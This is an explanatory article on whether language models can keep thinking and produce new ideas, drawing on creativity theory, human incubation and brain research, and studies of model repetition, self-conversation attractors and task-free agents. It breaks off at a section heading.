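# Can language models think continuously and keep producing new ideas?

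## What exactly is in dispute?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write software, and have recently contributed to research mathematics. People who do this kind of work also keep thinking without being asked, learn from their earlier thoughts, and occasionally reach an idea that changes their field. Researchers disagree about whether language models could do the same if many of them were left running for a long time, and about what the models lack if they couldn't.

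The best-known form of the doubt comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, why systems that hold nearly everything people have written down had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. For example, he said, a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in the overlap.

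Amodei mostly accepted the premise. He said models showed ordinary creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but had made no big discoveries. He thought this was largely because a discovery probably takes both the facts and a fairly high level of skill in putting them together. He thought models were close to making discoveries in biology, where broad knowledge matters more than in physics. Patel's stronger point was that such a large advantage in knowledge should already have led to discoveries, even for a mediocre thinker. Amodei said he had no real answer to that.

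The economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the question in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, on Marginal Revolution. In 2023 he had quipped, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He was now less sure, and he repeated Patel's report that nobody had offered a good answer.

If Amodei was right, the puzzle goes away as models get better, whereas if Tabarrok's quip was right, it goes away once people ask the right questions or have models ask themselves questions. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, argued that same month for a third possibility, that models lack something that more skill of the same kind would not supply. He wrote that language models "have never done anything important", and that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, written nothing anyone would want to read in ten years, and made "precisely zero" new connections in any science.

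A single case could refute the claim of "precisely zero", and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked readers of an online forum for one. He started with a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help on the internet. A language model gave the chemist a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a different setup, which worked. The chemist assumed that the model had picked the idea up somewhere, but searched for it with the details in hand and found nothing. Demski concluded only that it was plausible that models build up a picture of the world from scattered information, and that the picture contains some things no single text states.

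The other cases readers offered show how hard it is to agree on even one example. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, had found a cap set (a collection of points in a grid, no three of them in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, a result mathematicians already had some interest in. But the language model's role was to write millions of small programs inside an evolutionary search, and a sceptic in the thread called this a very untypical way for a model to prove something. Another reader pointed to a paper by the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who credited language models with an interesting conjecture and a cleaner proof of it than their own. They had already proved the result, though, and had picked the good proof out of many wrong ones. Wyeth's own standard was producing conceptual knowledge, and he counted any open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose.

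One participant thought looking for a single case was beside the point, because models had of course produced some insight somewhere, as a generator of random words would too, given time. The participant asked instead whether anyone could get a model, on its own, both to generate and to recognise real scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do. Recognition matters because if a researcher who already suspects the answer feeds a model hints and reads ten suggestions, one of them will probably sound right, but the researcher will have done the essential part by picking it out.

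These positions all date from early 2025, and events have since changed the question. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, which starts from the premise that language models have made new discoveries in many fields and examines how much they have raised the overall rate of discovery. Wyeth wrote the same year that the predictions in his post were probably wrong.

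### How a language model runs

Much of the argument about what models lack depends on mechanical facts about how they work. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token it knows. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. Then the computation runs again on the text that is now one token longer. In symbols, the network supplies

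*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ ; *θ*),

the probability of the next token given the tokens so far, where *θ* stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that store what training taught it. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand rounds of this.

The tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ have to fit into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one moment. The window serves as working memory. A fact that is in neither the window nor the weights cannot affect the next token. The weights do not change during ordinary use. They change during training, when a separate program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next and calculates how far to adjust each weight, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Once training ends and the company releases the model, the system stops learning permanently,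 according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. Continual learning, which means lasting change in what a system knows and can do, made while it is in use, would remove this separation between training and use.

A model is idle between requests, so it doesn't keep thinking about a question after answering it. The next conversation starts from the same weights and contains nothing from the last one unless software copies the old text in. Amodei made a related point in the 2023 interview when Patel asked what salary Claude would be worth as an employee. He said the comparison was hard because chatbots answer one question or a few and lack a long life of prior experience.

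Developers have since added two things to this basic machine. One is the reasoning trace, intermediate text that a model writes before it gives its answer. Models learned to write useful traces through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on math and programming puzzles whose answers a computer can check. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, models came to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, though nobody had shown them how. Every notable AI company released at least one such model in 2025. A model writes a trace with the same next-token computation it uses for any other text. The trace helps because each intermediate result becomes input for everything the model writes after it.

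The other addition is the agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools and notes. The software carries out the model's instructions, such as searching for something or running a program, then puts the results into the context window and calls the model again. This can repeat for hours or days. Long runs overflow the window, so agents use compaction, in which the model summarises everything so far and continues from the summary (Willison, 2026). Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent has saved it in a file.

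Everyone in the dispute agrees that a few lines of code can keep a model running indefinitely by feeding its output back to it. They disagree about what such a run produces and whether anything accumulates over time. Some think the loop needs a different goal from the usual one of finishing a task. The essayist Gwern Branwen, for instance, has proposed a background process that combines stored concepts and keeps the interesting pairs.

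"Thinking" is a reasonable word for what happens in such a loop if it means only forming intermediate results and using them to reach later ones. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* defends a functional description of this kind, in which some of what happens inside a model is analogous to reasoning by analogy. Part of the evidence is that models have internal representations of abstract properties, such as spatial relations or the truth of a claim, and that researchers can change a model's behaviour by manipulating these representations. The dispute about new ideas does not depend on whether any experience accompanies the process, since a proof found without experience is still a proof.

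### One new idea, a stream of them, and a human pace

People on both sides often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model can have a new idea at all. One good case establishes it, but it is hard to show that a case is good. A model has read so much that a failure to find the idea elsewhere, like the chemist's, never quite proves that it was absent from the training text. Credit is also hard to divide, since a person usually chose the problem, wrote the prompt and picked the answer worth keeping. The result also has to be worth something. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining a few known facts together. Producing an interesting one is harder, and researchers judge interest partly by taste and fashion.

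A stronger claim is that a model can sustain idea generation, which means producing distinct, worthwhile ideas over a long run, with later ones building on earlier ones. A hundred successes from a hundred fresh conversations would not show this, because none of them built on the others. One argument for the stronger claim starts from the weaker one. If a model can make one small step of progress, running it again from the new position will produce another, without limit. Wyeth rejected this in the 2025 exchange, arguing that conceptual insight does not generally come as a sum of small steps. The optimists in the thread replied that a model trained on really hard problems would have to learn to pose smaller problems for itself along the way, and that these would often be new. A sceptic answered that telepathy would be useful to animals too, the point being that usefulness creates pressure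 towards an ability but does not put it within reach. Neither argument settles much without evidence from actual long runs.

People also disagree about how models compare with humans in the rate and depth of their ideas. The answer on rate may depend on whether ideas are counted per hour, per dollar or per problem attempted, and on whether the comparison is with a typical scientist or a whole field. It may also depend on the subject. METR finds that the discovery of software vulnerabilities sped up sharply in 2026, that mathematics probably sped up too, though this is hard to measure, and that the public record of improvements to algorithms shows no clear change. Those counts include work by people using AI as well as by AI alone, so they are weak evidence of how fast a model works by itself.

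Producing new ideas at a human rate does not require sustained thought. A company could run a million short, separate attempts and keep the few that succeed, and it might match the output of a university department even if no run built on its own ideas. This strategy looks least likely to work for deep ideas.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Definitions of depth usually start with the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. She argues that both kinds can come about by combination, exploration or transformation.

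Combination joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, if at all. Her scientific example is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Patel's question about symptoms and cures is about this kind of creativity.

Exploration produces new ideas within an accepted style of thinking. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, a set of mostly unstated rules that determine what counts as legitimate. In a shorter essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), she gives the example of another molecule within a known area of chemistry. Boden doesn't mean it as an insult that most of what professional scientists do is exploration, since even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

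Transformation changes one of the rules, allowing ideas that nobody could have had before. For example, if organic molecules must be strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. August Kekulé suggested that it was one. His suggestion opened up aromatic chemistry, which chemists explored for many years.

Boden concedes that no sharp line separates exploring from transforming. Even a slight change to the rules allows something the old rules forbade, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Some theorists treat transformation as exploration one level up, through the space of possible rules. Boden answers that exploring leaves all the initial rules unchanged, while transforming changes at least one. That is true, but it does not help much with borderline cases.

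A step-change idea, such as Kekulé's ring, opens new questions or methods rather than taking the next step along a known line. This differs from Boden's transformation because she classifies ideas by how they arise, while a step change is identified by what follows from it. Harvey's idea of the heart as a pump arose by combination, but it still changed physiology. The RAND commentary describes something close to a step change when it distinguishes conceptual ideas, such as natural selection or gravity as curved spacetime, from feats of computation, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. A conceptual idea, once explained in words, lets other people understand something and build on it.

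That makes step changes slow to identify. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for claiming that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. Nobody can yet know all the consequences of a result published this summer. In an early assessment, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) describes the proofs that models produced in 2026 as generally either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. In Boden's terms, these are mostly exploration and combination.

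In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer, although most people expect transformation to be. She reasoned that a program can alter its own rules at random, and evolutionary programs already did so. A computer could also combine concepts endlessly, but it lacked the worldly knowledge that people use to see which combinations are good. Language models now have something like that knowledge, which is why Patel's question matters, but having it does not guarantee that they can tell valuable combinations from worthless ones.

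## How do people go on having ideas when they are not working on a problem?

People spend much of the day thinking about something other than what they are doing, which psychologists call mind-wandering. It takes up as much as half of waking thought in studies that ask people at odd moments what is on their minds, according to *Mind the gap*, a paper that connects computational and brain research on creativity. Some famous ideas seem to have come from mind-wandering. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that one came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, on a trip that had made him forget his work. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the ring structure of benzene in a dream.

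Anecdotes can't show how often this happens, since nobody records the bus rides on which no idea arrived.

### When physicists and writers get their ideas

In two separate studies, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019, *When the Muses Strike*) surveyed 72 theoretical physicists and 113 professional writers every night for one or two weeks. Each person described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came.

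In both studies, 57 percent of the ideas came while the person was actively pursuing the project. About 20 percent came during mind-wandering, which counted only if the person was both doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. The rest came in situations between these two, such as working on another project or thinking about the problem at home. Physicists relied on deliberate work a little more than writers did.

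People rated the ideas they had while mind-wandering about as creative and important as their other ideas, both on the day and when researchers asked again three or six months later. Mind-wandering seemed to matter more for problems people were stuck on. In the first study, it accounted for 26 percent of the ideas about these problems and 14 percent of the ideas about problems that were going well. In the second study, the figures were 20 and 9 percent.

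Even among the ideas that felt like an "aha" moment, only 25 percent in the first study and 22 percent in the second came during mind-wandering. *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, by Murray, Liang and colleagues, misdescribes this research as finding that enlightening solutions came more often during mind-wandering than during focused thought.

All of this evidence is correlational and depends on people's reports of their own thoughts. People also spend many hours not working, so a fifth of the ideas could come from those hours even if the hourly rate is low. Gable and colleagues concede this but reply that it is notable such ideas occur at all.

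### Breaks help a little

Unlike diaries, experiments can show whether time away from a problem helps to produce ideas, because the experimenter decides who gets a break. In the usual design, people work on a problem, do something else for a while and then return to it, and the experimenter compares them with a group that had no break. The improvement that can follow a break is called incubation.

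*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira in which participants had to join pieces of chain into a necklace without going over a budget. After they got stuck, one group filled in a short questionnaire and carried on, while another left for four hours. People who take a break from this problem after struggling with it are more likely to solve it later.

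Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 studies of this kind in 2009. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* reports an average effect of *d* = 0.29, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who took a break did better than about 61 percent of those who didn't. The benefit was larger when people did something undemanding during the break than when they did something demanding or nothing.

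Nobody has settled why breaks help. One theory is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* defends a version of this theory, partly because the break activity that helped most in one comparison took some attention but left enough capacity for unconscious work. *Creativity*, a review of research on incubation, gives more ordinary explanations: people relax, forget the details that misled them, or come back with a different approach. If forgetting explains the effect, people don't need to think about the problem during the break, and a language model might benefit similarly from starting again with an empty context window.

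*Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* tested whether sleep helps people solve problems, as Kekulé's dream suggests it might, and found no advantage. On matchstick puzzles, solution rates at the retest were 67 and 73 percent in the two groups that slept, and 88 and 91 percent in the two that stayed awake. On a harder puzzle, which asks people to connect nine dots, the sleep and wake groups had overlapping ranges of solution rates. With only about twenty people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. It is also a single study of puzzles that take minutes, so it is weak evidence about a chemist who has thought about a molecule for years.

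### Does the wandering itself help?

Undemanding breaks may work best because they leave the mind free to wander. Baird and colleagues tested this in 2012 with the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. After a first attempt, some participants did an easy task, some did a demanding one, some rested, and some went straight on to the second attempt. Those given the easy task reported more mind-wandering than those given the demanding one, and they then produced more creative new uses than any other group.

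The result became influential, with 914 citations by April 2021, but it supports a narrower causal claim than people often take from it. Baird and colleagues controlled which task people did, so they could attribute the gain to the task. They only measured mind-wandering, in a single report at the end of the break, so the gain may have come from another difference between easy and hard tasks, such as how tired they leave people.

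Later attempts to find the effect mostly failed. Smeekens and Kane ran several experiments in 2016 and found no relation between mind-wandering during the break and creativity after it. Steindorf and colleagues found none either, using a 12-minute break. Both teams measured how much people's minds wandered but didn't try to change it.

Murray and colleagues tried to change how much people's minds wandered. In the closer of their two replications, 257 people listed uses for a marble or a balloon and then spent 12 minutes watching digits on a screen. The easy task was to say whether each red digit was odd or even, and the hard task was to answer for the digit two places earlier, which takes constant attention. When questioned during the task, people said their minds were elsewhere 44 percent of the time in the easy condition and 13 percent in the hard one. Yet raters gave their second lists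 almost the same average score for creativity, 2.48 out of 5 after the easy task and 2.51 after the hard one. The other study, which left out the first attempt and so gave people nothing to incubate, also found no difference.

A few results point the other way. *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation* (Leszczynski, Chaieb and colleagues, 2017) found that mind-wandering went with slower reactions during a dull task but better problem solving after it. The problems were to find the one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for cottage, Swiss and cake. Each has a single right answer, unlike the alternate uses task, so mind-wandering may help with one kind of problem and not the other. This finding is also correlational. *Propensity or diversity?* points out that mindfulness exercises during a break have also helped in some experiments, although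 they should reduce mind-wandering.

The case for breaks is thus much better than the case for mind-wandering as the reason they work.

### The brain at rest

Neuroscientists discovered the default mode network largely as a by-product of other work. This set of brain regions is more active when a person is not occupied with an outside task. In 1979 David Ingvar measured blood flow in 11 people who were awake but resting. He saw raised levels in the frontal lobe and took them as a sign of spontaneous thought, according to *An improved neuroanatomical model of the default-mode network*. Researchers then began to use positron emission tomography, which tracks brain activity with a radioactive tracer, to see which regions a task activates, often using rest as the comparison. Rest turned out to be a poor baseline because the same regions kept showing more activity at rest than during the tasks.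 *Default Positions* (Callard, Smallwood and Margulies, 2012) traces the discovery of the network to a meta-analysis meant to explain this pattern.

Marcus Raichle and colleagues proposed that the pattern was a "default mode" of brain function. Its main regions are the posterior cingulate cortex and the medial frontal cortex, near the midline of the brain, and the angular gyrus, further out towards the back (*Task-Induced Deactivation from Rest Extends beyond the Default Mode Brain Network*). Separately, Bharat Biswal discovered that signals from the brain's left and right movement areas rise and fall together even when a person is not moving, which helped researchers think of resting activity in terms of networks.

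*The impact of transcranial random noise stimulation (tRNS) on alpha coherence* describes a common account in which three brain networks work together to produce ideas. The default mode network draws material from memories of facts and past events, the executive control network evaluates and selects it according to the person's goals, and the salience network switches between the two. This account is a hypothesis, and Callard and Margulies (2014), in *What we talk about when we talk about the default mode network*, describe disputes about the default mode network's function, location and even definition.

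Most of the evidence that links these networks to creativity is correlational. Beaty, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, scanned people during a creativity test and found that activity in the default and executive networks became more closely coupled. *Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (2025), the largest study, combined ten samples totaling 2,433 people from five countries. The researchers scanned people at rest, counted how often their brains switched between the two networks and compared the counts with scores on creativity tests. The number of switches predicted creativity but not general intelligence, and creativity scores were highest when neither network dominated. In another 31 people, the brain switched more often while they were producing creative ideas than during a control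 task.

This study is large enough to make the link fairly secure, but it can't show that switching makes people creative. To test whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the network and see what changes.

*The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* (Shofty, Gonen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment done during brain tumour operations in which surgeons keep the patient awake to locate areas needed for speech. Thirteen patients did the alternate uses task while a weak current disrupted a small patch of cortex. The researchers aimed the current at the default mode network in nine patients and outside it in four. Patients came up with fewer uses under the current, but the uses were no less original. In the comparison the researchers had planned, the drop was no different between the two groups. A difference appeared only when they regrouped the patients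 by how closely the connections of the stimulated spot resembled the standard default mode network. The experiment is good evidence that stimulation can reduce the number of ideas people have, but much weaker evidence that the default mode network is the reason.

Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, stimulated the default mode network in nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. This time originality fell, but the number and variety of answers did not change significantly. The fall was small, from 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 2 that measures how far an answer's meaning is from the object, and it went away when the current stopped. Stimulation had no measurable effect on the patients' wandering thoughts. All nine sites were inside the network, so the result can't show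 that stimulation elsewhere would have done less. The two experiments share an author but found effects on different parts of creativity.

Bartoli and colleagues also found that the default mode network was more active while patients recounted their wandering thoughts than while their minds were wandering. They suggest that active recall from memory drives much of the network's activity. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that the network is specialized for daydreaming and that machines need to copy it.

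### Four features to compare

The first feature is unprompted activity. A person's brain is always active, while a language model is idle between requests. *From Anomalies to Essential Scientific Revolution?* reports Raichle's estimate that responding to the outside world uses at most 5 percent of the brain's energy. Much of the rest has nothing to do with thinking, but people do return to unfinished problems without being told to. Branwen's background process would imitate this unprompted return.

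Unprompted thoughts are of little use unless people can tell which ones deserve attention. *Scientific Creativity* argues that most of the combinations people form in daydreams are useless, and that good ones turn up only because people daydream so often. People seem to select partly by their goals. *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* points out that samples of people's wandering thoughts contain elements of planning, so the thoughts are less random than they feel. The feeling of insight also helps, though people can't fully trust it. The physicists and writers in the diary studies rated their "aha" ideas higher than their other ideas on the day, but months later the ratings of the "aha" ideas had fallen more than those of the others.

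Lasting learning is harder to see in these experiments, because their breaks lasted hours at most. It is easier to see in the diary studies, because most of the physicists who took part had years of experience. Apart from a few doctoral students, they had earned their doctorates an average of 9 years earlier in one study and 13 in the other. Years of study had already changed them before they had the ideas they recorded away from work, and an idea that held up could change how they approached the next problem, whereas a model's weights don't change when it has a good idea.

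The fourth feature is a community that checks ideas and builds on them. In the diary studies, only the person who had an idea judged it, whereas in science other researchers also help decide which ideas to keep. Kekulé's dream mattered because other chemists could test the ring and build on it. Communities also make mistakes, as Semmelweis's colleagues did about hand-washing, but they let one person start from another's idea. Much of what people call human creativity comes from this whole arrangement, and few scientists would match it working alone.

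## How long can a language model keep going before it repeats itself or loses the thread?

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. When it continues its own output with no task, it usually starts repeating itself within a few hundred tokens. One base model wrote "Highly recommended" over and over for two thousand tokens. Models trained to follow instructions are less likely to get stuck on a phrase, but without a task they tend to drift towards the same few subjects. Agents that have a task and get results from their tools can work for days.

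### Why text that feeds on itself repeats

Because a model reads its own output, a phrase that occurs twice becomes more likely to occur a third time, and the third occurrence raises the probability again. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. In an example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the probability of the word "located" rose almost every time the sentence containing it was repeated. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that the effect was strong under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, and weaker when the software picked with some randomness.

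Models probably learn to repeat themselves from ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) divided the English Wikipedia into stretches of 1,024 tokens and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch, the more likely it was to come next. An article that has mentioned glaciers six times will probably mention them again, so a model that predicts text well has to raise the probability of words it has already seen. Human writers eventually change the subject, but a model that reads only its own output can keep raising the probability of the same words until almost nothing else is likely.

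Repeated rewriting shows the process in a simple form. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Each round depended only on the sentence from the round before. Under greedy decoding the model is close to a fixed function *f*, with

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the sentence after round *t*. The first time a sentence recurs, everything after it has to recur as well. Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba, went back and forth between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue."

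Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Alternating between two prompts produced even more, but some sentences kept recurring, as they did when two different models took turns. When the models rewrote whole paragraphs, they rarely repeated a paragraph exactly within 50 rounds, but they often repeated individual sentences. The task asks a model to keep the meaning the same, so a lack of new ideas is expected. But the experiment shows that neither randomness nor a second model reliably prevents repetition.

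In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, reply to each other for 25 turns. The researchers started 50 conversations with sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers, and 35 ended in a loop. One of these began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and finished as a list of local places the writer liked to go. The other 15 avoided a loop, though some jumped to unrelated material such as computer code. Each model saw only the other's last message, of at most 50 tokens, so the result may not carry over to models that can see the whole conversation.

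### A new subject every few hundred tokens

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tried to stop a base model from degenerating by imitating the three brain networks that, on one account, work together to produce ideas. The system had a monitor that looked for notable moments in the text, a second model that judged them, and a mechanism that cleared old text and started a new subject. Ono Filho then compared 24 conditions to see which parts of the system mattered.

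Each run began with one of ten opening sentences, such as one about a baker who could never get the same count of the morning's loaves. Every condition used the same ten. The model had to continue the text for 4,500 tokens, and in almost all conditions the software blocked the token that normally ends a text. Most conditions ran only on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, but the main comparisons also ran on a smaller Qwen model and on OLMo 2.

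Claude Opus 5 scored passages of 96 tokens from 0 to 10, after reading the 600 tokens that came before each one. It scored them for surprise, for coherence and for connection, which meant bringing together distant parts of the earlier text, or something old and something new, in a way that made sense. These are the average scores for the larger Qwen model:

| Condition | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
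|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 300 tokens, old text cleared | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |
| Full brain-inspired system | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

The repetition penalty divides a token's probability by 1.15*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of times the token occurred in the last 512 positions. This stopped the literal loops, but the text was still not very surprising. Changing the subject helped more. The software inserted a phrase such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," as though the model had written it, and the model continued from there. The full system did no better than these inserted phrases on either Qwen model. On OLMo 2 it scored higher for surprise and coherence, apparently because clearing the old text stopped the model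 from writing website boilerplate.

Interruptions seem to help because they introduce a new subject. A paragraph break made no detectable difference, and inserting "And so, as before," was, if anything, worse than doing nothing. Reinserting the opening sentence or a passage from earlier in the run was as bad as not interrupting. Interrupting at regular intervals worked as well as interrupting at the moments the monitor flagged.

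Clearing the old text at each interruption raised the scores further. This loosely resembles the idea that breaks help people solve problems by letting them forget, though the base model had no problem to solve. Some of the gain came from how Claude scored the passages. After a reset, the model often wrote a new short story that went back to the opening sentence, and Claude counted that as connection.

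A bigger problem was that copying inflated the connection scores. The software interrupted with the same four phrases in rotation, and the model began repeating what it had written the last time each phrase appeared. When the interruptions came every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80 percent of the passages after them were mostly verbatim copies. Claude often could not recognise the copying, because the original was more than 600 tokens back, and it gave the copies high marks for surprise and especially for connection. Ono Filho therefore recalculated the results using only fresh passages. Compared with the penalty alone, the interruption still raised surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the interval, but it raised connection by only 0.7 to 0.9. Before this correction, the gain in connection with an interruption every 150 tokens had appeared to be 2.4 points.

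None of the runs became an integrated piece of writing or kept producing new ideas. Claude also rated each run as a whole, with the inserted phrases removed, and no condition scored above 2.5 out of 10 for integration, development, coherence or surprise. Text with an interruption every 150 tokens scored 0.1 for surprise, compared with 1.4 for text with only the repetition penalty, because it read as a series of restarts. Ono Filho tried to fix this by having Claude check the text before each interruption and let the model continue if the latest passage was good. Claude let 40 of 300 passages continue, but the finished texts were no better.

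Stories can't show whether the extra variety is useful, so Ono Filho also tried a problem with a measurable answer. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and have to fit into as few bins as possible. The model wrote short functions that decide which bin each item goes into. When the software suggested a new angle every 300 tokens, the model wrote an average of 9.2 valid functions per run instead of 2.0, and 5.1 distinct ones instead of 1.8. The best function in each run was no better than without the suggestions. Clearing the old text as well improved the best function slightly, but mostly only to the level of best fit, a standard rule that the model had received as an example.

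These results come from a single author and small models, and a model supplied most of the scores. A second scoring model, Kimi K2.6, ranked the conditions in much the same order. Three human readers did too when they rated surprise, but the passages they read could include the inserted phrases, and they found the uninterrupted text more coherent. Ono Filho also wrote down a prediction and then repeated the main comparison with ten new opening sentences. The interruption raised surprise again, by 0.8 points on fresh passages. One instruction-trained model showed the same pattern at a lower level, but Ono Filho ran it without the chat format it was trained to use.

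### When models talk to each other

One way to keep an instruction-trained model going without a task is to have it talk to a copy of itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports on 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom."

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by turn 30 most of the conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points) and says it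 emerged without intentional training.

When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the spiritual phase. So some of the strangest behaviour comes from making models continue past the point where they would have stopped, as also happened with the base models in Ono Filho's study.

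Other models behave similarly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual phases in the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. But even Claude models differ in where their conversations end up. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of later tests, reports that about half the conversations between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, the most common subject was uncertainty, also in half the conversations. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55 percent of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops of self-comment instead of emojis or bliss, so they were more coherent but still repetitive.

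Models still drift when they are given a subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that differences between topics would not dominate. Debates between copies of the same model started in roughly the same place whichever model was used, then moved towards an area characteristic of that model. This also happened when the models had no sides to argue, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random choices.

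One of the statistics in the study is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping measured how well each model's end points were separated from those of its nearest neighbour by dividing the average squared distance between the two sets by the model's own spread. They take values above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored above 1. But the average squared distance between sets *A* and *B* is always

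*d*²(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + ‖*μ*(*A*) − *μ*(*B*)‖²,

where *W* is the spread of a set around its centre *μ*. This includes *W*(*A*), so dividing by *W*(*A*) can't give less than 1, even when the two sets overlap completely. The repeated debates that ended in similar places are better evidence.

When two different models debated, each became more like the other, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the debate, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Pairing models from different developers therefore changes where a conversation ends up, but that still depends on where each model ends up when it talks to itself.

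Ko and Geiping mention the possible explanation that each copy reflects its partner's tendencies back slightly stronger. If a tendency grew by 10 percent per turn, for example, it would be 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This would be similar to how repeated words build up, but with a theme or tone instead of a phrase.

### Agents with notes and no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents a memory and told them they could do what they wanted. The study ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the model wrote a note to itself, and the software started the next cycle with that note and the earlier messages. The model could also store entries in a database that lasted for the whole run and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when asked.

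In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four it ran experiments on itself, such as trying to predict its own next action, and in the other seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. The behavior depended largely on the model. The agent always chose a project with GPT-5 and o3 and always turned to philosophy with Claude Opus 4.1. But Szeider used settings with little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike, so three similar runs of one model are only modest evidence of a stable tendency.

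In one of the o3 runs, the agent came close to continuously producing new ideas. It began with algorithms inspired by ant colonies, in which simulated ants mark good routes with a chemical trail that later ants follow. In the third to fifth cycles, the agent proposed a negative trail that would repel ants from bad routes, and wrote out an algorithm. It then analysed a small version mathematically, connected it to a technique from reinforcement learning, and wrote a program to test whether the negative trail could act as a safety measure. In the last cycle, it worked through the program step by step and found four bugs.

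Each step in this run built on the one before, which none of the base models managed. The agent called the negative trail a new idea, but someone may have thought of it before. The agent also couldn't run its program, so it never tested its prediction that the new algorithm would fail less often.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar agent that set its own tasks and kept notes outside the context window, and reports that this was enough for projects with several steps. Neither study shows what would happen over weeks. Szeider's software warned an agent when its reflections became too similar to earlier ones. The warning rarely appeared, but the runs lasted only ten cycles.

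### Running on a task

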